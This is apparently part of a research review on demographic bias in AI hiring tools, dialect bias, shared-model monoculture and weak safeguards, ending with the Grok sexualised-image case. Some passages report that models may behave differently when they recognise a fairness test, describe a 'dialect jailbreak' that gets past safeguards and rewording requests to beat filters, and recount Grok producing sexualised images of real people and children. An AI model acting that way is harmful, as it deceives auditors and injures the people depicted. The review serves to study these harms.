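| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01 in favour of Black names | 0.84 in favour of women |
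| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | No clear gap | 0.53 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60 in favour of Black names | 0.67 in favour of women |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one to favour white-sounding names. In percentage points, its gap was almost the same as the average at human employers, but it advanced far more applicants. The human gap was therefore 9% of the contact rate for Black names, while the model's was a little over 2% of its rate. But the model also rejected applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names, which is a larger relative gap.

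Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Testing 14 models increases the chance that at least one gap is a fluke. The two smallest gaps, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, do not meet a stricter threshold that accounts for this.

The gender test covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs for each. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women and two showed no clear gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* also reports that, across its models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

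Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the direction of bias between generations. But their evidence for a reversal includes only one older model, GPT-3.5, and a model's release date is a poor guide to how it treats applicants. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists earlier studies in which Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured women and minorities, and in which researchers disagreed about GPT-3.5. Of the two Llama models in the table, both released in the same year, only one had a racial gap.

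### From pairs to percentage points

The gap depends entirely on the pairs in which a model advanced one applicant and rejected the other. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. It treated both applicants alike in the other 22,628 pairs. The calculation is:

953 − 443 = 510

510 ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

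McNemar's test measures how surprising this imbalance would be if race made no difference. In that case, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each group. If *b* is the number of split pairs that favour one group and *c* the number that favour the other, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

χ² = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 259,081 ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

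Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. A value above 6.63 would occur by chance only 1% of the time, so 185.6 is very strong evidence of a difference. The test treats the pairs as independent, although each job posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues used a second method to allow for this and estimated the gap at between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

For GPT-5.4-mini, the split pairs numbered 871 and 904. The same formula gives about 0.6, well within the range of chance. The model split more of its pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did (7.4% compared with 5.8%), but the splits did not consistently favor either racial group. Some may be responses to particular names, and others may be random, because even on this setting a model can answer the same question differently. Names may therefore still affect individual applicants even when the average gap is near zero.

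### Five recent models with no confirmed gap

Lukk suggests one reason audits disagree. In that study, 14 models judged requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. They favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking them side by side. If this happens generally, two careful audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions because one used ratings and the other used rankings.

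In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the pattern also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they combined 12 applications, which had no demographic details, with 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

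In each of the three fields and three formats, Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women with men, for a total of 36 planned comparisons. With a 5% threshold, chance would produce one or two false positives in 36 tests, so they corrected for multiple testing. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

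The models showed at most a small racial gap in hiring, and it favored Black-sounding names. When the models rated applications individually, those names scored an average of 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and the advantage appeared in four of the five models. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black-sounding and white-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

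One model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both audits. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that it rated Black-sounding names very slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues used far more job postings and could detect smaller effects.

### What a null result can rule out

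Every audit has a detection floor, the smallest difference it can reliably find. The floor falls as researchers collect more cases and rises when answers vary for reasons other than the name. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran report a floor of 0.47 percentage points, meaning their audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

A two-point gap shared by all five models would almost certainly have shown up, but a 0.4-point gap might not have, and a group would lose 4,000 interviews in every million applications from a gap that size. Averaging can also hide a two-point gap in one model, because the average would be only 0.4 points if the other four had none. Vohra and Ravikiran examined hiring ratings and rankings separately for each model and confirmed no gap, but each test had less data.

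They also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings, sized in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the rankings normally vary. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero.

Lukk found that models ranked Asian names 0.067 positions lower in requests for aid. After collecting more data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large for Black names in hiring, but not in lending or triage, where the smallest differences they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

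They warn that their results do not prove the models are fair. Their audit used synthetic applications, short prompts and mostly models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and an employer's product may differ in all three respects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

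Names are also only one signal of a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A model that treats people the same regardless of name may therefore still treat them differently based on dialect or other indirect signals.

### How a test can create its own result

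The order in which applications were listed mattered about as much as any demographic trait suggested by the applicants' names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference could be due to chance, so order did not clearly matter more.

Roy and colleagues found an order effect in the opposite direction. All four models they tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. The studies used different models and formats, so a vendor cannot assume that one position always helps. An auditor who always lists white-sounding names first could mistake an order effect for racial bias.

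In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open-weight models to choose between résumés whose descriptions of community activities hinted at different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to pick a winner, minority applicants appeared to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. American regulators usually treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine then did at least 94% of the time.

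Statistical shortcuts can also exaggerate bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of six groups, defined by three racial categories and two genders. In an early draft, they reported a substantial disparity because the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same test. They later showed that this ratio would average 2.25 even with no bias, because the highest and lowest of six numbers usually lie further apart than two numbers do. After correcting for this, they found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest.

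Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and four identical résumés with names from four racial groups don't resemble ordinary work. Lukk compared obvious tests with disguised ones, in which the requests also described different situations. When models divided $10,000 among the requests, the racial disparity was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

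Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the purpose had been. When given a list of possible answers, the models identified every obvious test as a test of fairness. When answering in their own words, they identified 89% of them. They identified 70% of disguised tests with the list and 2% without it. But with the list, they also gave this answer for 74% of rankings that contained no demographic contrast, so offering "fairness test" as an option had evidently prompted the answer.

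It is also unclear whether recognising a test changed the models' decisions. They ranked identical applications as equal in every obvious test, possibly to hide a preference, but they also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are sensible for equal applications, so these ties are weak evidence of how the models would treat applicants with different strengths.

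### Where the November 2026 studies conflict

In a November 2026 hiring study, Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a suitable salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human resources expert. Average estimates were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Racial differences were less consistent from model to model.

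GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for men. This seems to contradict the callback audit, in which Gao and colleagues found that the same model favoured women for interviews by 1.85 percentage points.

This is partly because Keita and colleagues changed more than names. A woman's résumé might call her "understanding" and a "people manager", while the man's version called him "technical" and a "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions raised the men's estimates, but the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect.

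The conflict remains for some models. With identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised estimates by 1.2% to 1.5% in the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models acting as ordinary recruiters. In the senior role, only Llama showed a clear effect. Gao and colleagues had found that DeepSeek and Llama models, possibly different versions, favoured women for interviews.

A model may favour a woman for an interview and still suggest paying her less. Lukk describes an earlier study that found this combination in GPT-3.5 and a Llama model. An employer that audited only its interview decisions would miss the difference in pay.

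In the other November study, Roy and colleagues tested 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The other three models showed no significant differences, but Roy and colleagues caution that this does not prove those models are neutral.

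They also tested Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. They found no significant difference on average, but the average hid large effects on individuals in both directions. For example, given the same weakened résumé for a computing job, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78.

### Do models simply reproduce old prejudice?

A model that only copied the prejudice in its training text should favour the same groups as human employers do. GPT-3.5-turbo's preferences matched employers' on race but less closely on gender, since it favoured men while the large American employers that Kline and colleagues tested showed no average preference for either sex. Most of the newer models matched employers poorly on both race and gender.

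Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models with humans more directly. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's race, gender and disability instead of hinting at them with names. They then compared the results for the 20 post-trained models with those of past experiments on employers.

| Comparison | Human employers | Models after post-training |
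|---|---|---|
| Black candidates against white candidates | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Women against men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled candidates against non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The comparison is inexact because a model may respond differently to a stated race than to a name. But Wang and colleagues also provide better evidence about the cause, from testing ten models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models showed only small demographic effects, but they barely responded to qualifications either. Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

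Models therefore don't always reproduce old prejudices. Post-training can reverse a familiar bias, but it can also leave other biases in place or make them worse, so safeguards don't affect all discrimination in the same way. Disabled candidates still do worse than equally qualified rivals, and the higher salary estimates for men follow a familiar pattern.

Applicants may also find bias in models harder to avoid than bias at particular companies. Wang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models, and all 20 favoured women, while 18 favoured Black candidates. If those preferences carry over into hiring software, applicants may not avoid them by applying to an employer that uses a different developer's model.

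## Bias that name tests miss

A model can pass a name audit and still react to an applicant's dialect or to the wording of a job advert. An audit of one employer also cannot detect whether many employers using the same model all reject the same applicants.

### Testing for dialect bias

Bias is covert when an indirect signal of someone's group triggers it and nobody has named the group. Sociolinguists study it in people by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners what they think of the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

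Researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Both versions meant the same thing and the prompt never mentioned race, so only the dialect could explain a consistent difference.

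Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words describing ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English most resembled the human stereotypes of the 1930s, and were more negative than any those studies had recorded. But when the prompt mentioned African Americans directly, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, so a developer who tested only with such prompts would have missed this bias.

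Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are good evidence that dialect can influence a model's decisions, but weak evidence of how much it would matter in a real product.

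Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were marking down any unusual writing, using Appalachian English and texts containing random noise. Neither could account for the result. The stereotypes also grew stronger as a text contained more features of African American English.

Two standard ways of improving models did not reduce covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this prejudice. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, had more positive associations with African Americans than the earlier GPT-3, but its associations with their dialect were not clearly different. This comparison covers only one pair of models, both now long out of date. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise open racism and train it out, but that the common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to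 treat dialects equally.

### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (May 2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets to test DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the two tweets in each pair separately in one test and side by side in another.

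Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference in ratings by how much the differences vary from pair to pair. If the standard version scored 0.3 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* would be 0.6, a medium effect. When the three models rated each tweet separately, they all scored the standard versions as more articulate, with *d* between 0.59 and 0.69. Most of the other gaps were smaller but in the same direction.

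Side-by-side rating enlarged most of the gaps, and for DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by about 52% on average. This matters for hiring software, which often compares applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such difference between rating and ranking when only names varied, so a format that works well for names may not work well for dialects.

The test may exaggerate the problem, because two tweets with the same meaning leave a model little to compare except their dialect. But the models could have given both tweets the same score. The effect also depends on the model, since side-by-side rating did not consistently increase covert bias in other versions of Llama.

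Stating each tweet's dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. A difference in wording may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that models are more positive when a prompt names the group. The older test named African Americans, while the newer one named only the dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting a group without training them to respect how its members write.

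Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated the two versions separately. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

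Few people write a résumé the way they write a tweet, so dialect probably matters less in résumé screening than these results suggest. It could matter more when software evaluates chat interviews or applicants' social media posts.

### When stating an identity matters more than dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026) compared how a user's stated identity and dialect affect the responses of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Haq and Saldías asked the models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests were in standard English from a user who claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others gave no identity but were in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The experiment produced more than 24,000 responses.

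Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than those who said they were white, while Qwen never refused. Gemma's gap almost disappeared when users signalled the same identity through dialect, but the answers to dialect users were slightly more negative in tone. When asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred vaguely to "legal trouble" if the user claimed to be Black or Singaporean, but mentioned his conviction if the user wrote in dialect.

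Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect lets users get past a model's safeguards. Their counts only partly support this. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which may reflect confusion over an unfinished sentence more than caution. Gemma gave 630 evasive answers to users who said they were Black, 116 to those writing in African American English and 95 to those writing in standard English with no stated identity. The large drop in evasions therefore came from leaving out the identity, and African American English drew no fewer evasions than standard English. Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, fits the jailbreak explanation better. The researchers also wrote the dialect requests themselves with a model's help, using one fixed sentence for each dialect.

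There is stronger evidence that a single word about the user's race changed how often Gemma helped. A safeguard that reacts to such words can worsen service for people who mention their race, and it does not protect against bias triggered by dialect.

### How filters and reward models contribute

Some likely causes are in the training process, and several of these are safeguards. Developers start with little text in African American English, and 13 of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove it than standard English. In one strictly filtered educational collection, only 0.0009% of documents contained the dialect.

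Filters also change which features of the dialect remain. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", is among the most common features of everyday African American English. A classifier found it more often than any other feature in the C4 web collection before the block list was applied, but far less often afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that this could affect speakers differently depending on their region or class.

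The filtering did remove many texts that native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable, so dropping the block list would also bring back more caricatures of the dialect. Filters were generally more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are available online. Developers may therefore gain more from finding better sources than from loosening their filters.

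Reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, add to the problem later in training. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It repeated the test after software translated the prompts and answers into African American Language, another name for the dialect. The models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

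Some of these errors affected safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. When the question and answers were in African American Language, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. For a question about putting down a sick dog, another reward model scored a supportive answer higher than a refusal, but scored the refusal higher when the answers were in African American Language.

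All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompts were in African American Language. This is not necessarily harmful, since *Rejected Dialects* cites research in which speakers of the dialect liked a chatbot less when it used the dialect. The scores may also reflect awkward translations. When people had written both versions, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. But that test mostly used tweets with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score replies to prompts.

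Neither study retrained a language model with better data or a fairer reward model to see whether covert bias fell. The causal chain is plausible, but nobody can yet say how much each step contributes.

### When the job advert changes the result

An employer's own words can also affect how a model treats different groups. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi, two researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, audited six small open-weight models. They asked each model to act as a recruitment agent and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The profiles stated the candidate's gender or race and almost nothing else.

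Women's average score was 6.72 when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 when adverts used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores rose from 6.85 to 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The job descriptions mattered more than the titles. Most of the effect on women remained when the researchers hid the titles, but none was detectable when they hid the descriptions.

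For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of job adverts. Both adverts in a pair had the same job title, but one emphasised equal opportunity and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way of excluding outsiders.

| Candidate's stated group | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
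| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Non-white candidates' scores fell furthest when the advert mentioned cultural fit, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty. On average, this drop mostly removed a lead that non-white candidates had under the other wording, and white candidates had the lowest average score with both wordings. The exception was Mistral's model, which scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advert mentioned fit.

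These effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the models had little information besides the candidate's group. The models were also recommending jobs to candidates, not screening applicants. Still, the results show a weakness in audits that report one average. The callback audit by Gao and colleagues used thousands of real job postings, and differences in their wording may have pushed the results in different directions. An employer that always writes in one style could see a gap very different from the average.

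### Ten employers and one model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The analogy is to farms that grow a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a common worry that if all employers or lenders share an algorithm, some applicants "might find themselves locked out of the market".

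Suppose a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is:

0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059, or about 6 people in a million

If all ten employers use one model in exactly the same way, they all wrongly reject the same 300,000 people. Whether or not the employers share a model, an audit of any one of them would find a 30% error rate, and the average applicant would pass seven screenings.

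When employers share a model, they can also magnify a gap between groups. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects 33% of one group and 30% of another. If their errors were independent, ten employers would all reject about 15 people per million in the first group and 6 in the second. If they shared one model, they would all reject 330,000 and 300,000. A name audit could detect the gap of 3 percentage points, but an employer might dismiss it as small, even though with a shared model it would exclude an extra 30,000 people per million in the first group.

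Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this effect. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

*H* = observed share failed by everyone ÷ product of the individual failure rates

A value of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example with one shared model, *H* is 0.3 ÷ 0.3¹⁰, or about 51,000. Real values should be far lower, because employers rarely use identical systems in identical ways.

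### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased this overlap, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Building different systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. Overlap was greater when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the model than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

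Choosing a different developer's model may offer less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Guessing randomly among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

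Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may be becoming more alike as they improve, or the questions that strong models still get wrong may have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

They found a similar pattern in hiring. Twenty models scored 1,800 pairings of a résumé and a job, and the researchers scored 450 of the pairings by hand. The models tended to differ from the human scores in the same direction, with a correlation between models' differences of roughly 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of this may come from the human scores, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

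Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% would get none, and if they all used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

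### What the calculation leaves out

Employers that buy the same model may write different prompts and job requirements, and other employers may use a different model or none. These differences can greatly reduce the number of applicants whom every employer rejects. The table uses the earlier example of a million qualified applicants and ten employers.

| Arrangement | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
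|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 6 |
| Five employers share a model, and five use independent systems | 729 |
| All ten share a model, but recruiters independently reverse 10% of wrong rejections | About 105,000 |
| All ten share a model, with no review | 300,000 |

Recruiters may not correct even that much. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a racially biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Recruiters may also never see applicants the software ranked too low.

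A more basic objection is that the calculation ignores how many jobs there are. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not employers share a model. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that described the worry.) In the example above, ten employers sharing a model would all approve the same 700,000 people, each of whom can accept only one job. Employers with vacancies left would have to consider applicants the model had rejected, so many of the 300,000 people who fail every screening might still find work.

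This is a strong reply to the claim that shared models increase unemployment, but it is weaker where the number of places is not fixed, for instance if lenders approve everyone who scores above a certain level. It also does not show who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing a model could make it more or less likely that a whole group gets no jobs, depending on how biased the available models are. If every model is extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that some group is shut out. If no model is that biased, a shared model cannot shut out a whole group, but several different models could still do so by chance.

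Real models seem to fall between these extremes, with moderate biases that often disadvantage the same groups. For example, all the models in the 2024 dialect study associated African American English with less prestigious work. An applicant who writes in that dialect might therefore gain little from employers using different models.

Shared models can also have advantages. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues had 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs. When all the employers used one model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. With the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A shared model therefore reduces the advantage of people who have time to apply widely, but a rejected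 applicant also gains less from trying again.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one model. But someone has to look across employers to find it. Kim and colleagues note that laws such as New York City's require companies to audit their hiring algorithms, while few researchers have studied how decisions overlap when several employers use the same algorithm. Measuring that overlap directly would require records of the same applicants at many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that privacy concerns often prevent researchers from getting such records.

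## Do weaker safeguards lead to more harm?

Safeguards can be weaker in several ways, and each needs its own comparison. A developer may do less post-training, so the model refuses fewer harmful requests or treats people less evenly. The company running a product may choose looser settings, such as a filter that lets more requests through. Someone may remove a safeguard after the model's release. A developer may also test so little that it never notices a safeguard is missing.

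| What is weaker | Comparison that would show an effect on harm |
|---|---|
| Post-training | Two versions of one model, trained alike except for the examples meant to prevent the harm, and given the same requests |
| Product settings | One model with a setting switched on for a random half of users and off for the rest |
| Control after release | The original model and altered copies of it, with a count of how people use each |
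| Testing before release | Similar launches with and without a test, with a record of the faults found and fixed |

Outsiders can rarely run these experiments because companies control the settings and hold the usage records. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a product before and after some change, when other things were changing too.

### How small differences add up

Suppose people send a model a million harmful requests. A filter that stops 99% of them lets 10,000 through, while one that stops 95% lets 50,000 through. A difference of four percentage points, which might look minor in a test report, produces five times as many harmful answers.

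This assumes that people try only once, but someone whose request fails can reword it. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a person who tried five times would get past the 99% filter about 5% of the time and the 95% filter about 23% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next. A company can also suspend an account after repeated attempts. Even so, a filter's score on single requests can overstate how well it stops determined users who keep trying.

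Total harm depends on both the number of harmful requests and the share that the filter misses. A 99% filter that faces 14 million harmful requests lets through 140,000, nearly three times as many as a 95% filter that faces one million. Total harm can therefore rise while safeguards improve, so a higher total doesn't show that safeguards got worse. Rough estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm fit this pattern. The rate of harmful responses fell between 2024 and 2025, but their number rose to 4 million because use tripled. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 total would have been 7.2 million.

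### The Grok images

The best-documented case of weak safeguards in a widely used product involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, and anyone can mention it in a public thread and get a public answer. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children, and the resulting images appeared in the same threads.

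Software for making such images already existed, but making and sharing one used to take four steps: finding a tool, supplying a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). On X, a single reply could do all of this, often using a photograph the victim had posted there.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

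Not all of these images were sexual. The *Times* reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with the help of AI and scaled up the result. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period.

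| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | About 65% | 3 million |

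According to Newswav, almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the *Times* figure. Most of the remaining difference between the two totals comes from what each group counted.

A larger uncertainty is how many of the images were abusive. CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so Musk's picture of himself would have met its definition. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish whether the people shown had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made against someone's will was probably lower.

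Consent is not in question for sexualised images of children, and CCDH found 101 of these in its sample. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) says the sample was drawn from more than 4.6 million images, which implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children in total. With only 101 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and mistakes in judging age would widen the range. Removing the images afterwards was a poor substitute for blocking them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images remained available at their direct URLs even after the posts were gone.

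### What changed after the restrictions

X first warned users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

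The second restriction partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly stopped producing pictures of women in bikinis but still showed them in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people on X. After X refused them official data access, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. About 50,000 of these included an image by Grok that they could analyse. A second AI model flagged 2,643 of the image conversations, and one researcher confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented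 themselves as the person shown.

The gap between this 3% and the 41% and 65% from January doesn't show that the restrictions removed most of the abuse, because the January estimates counted any sexualised picture, while the later study counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. Their own figure may also be too low. They checked only 100 of the conversations that the AI model had labelled harmless. If the model had missed one in every 100 of these, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would be about 4%.

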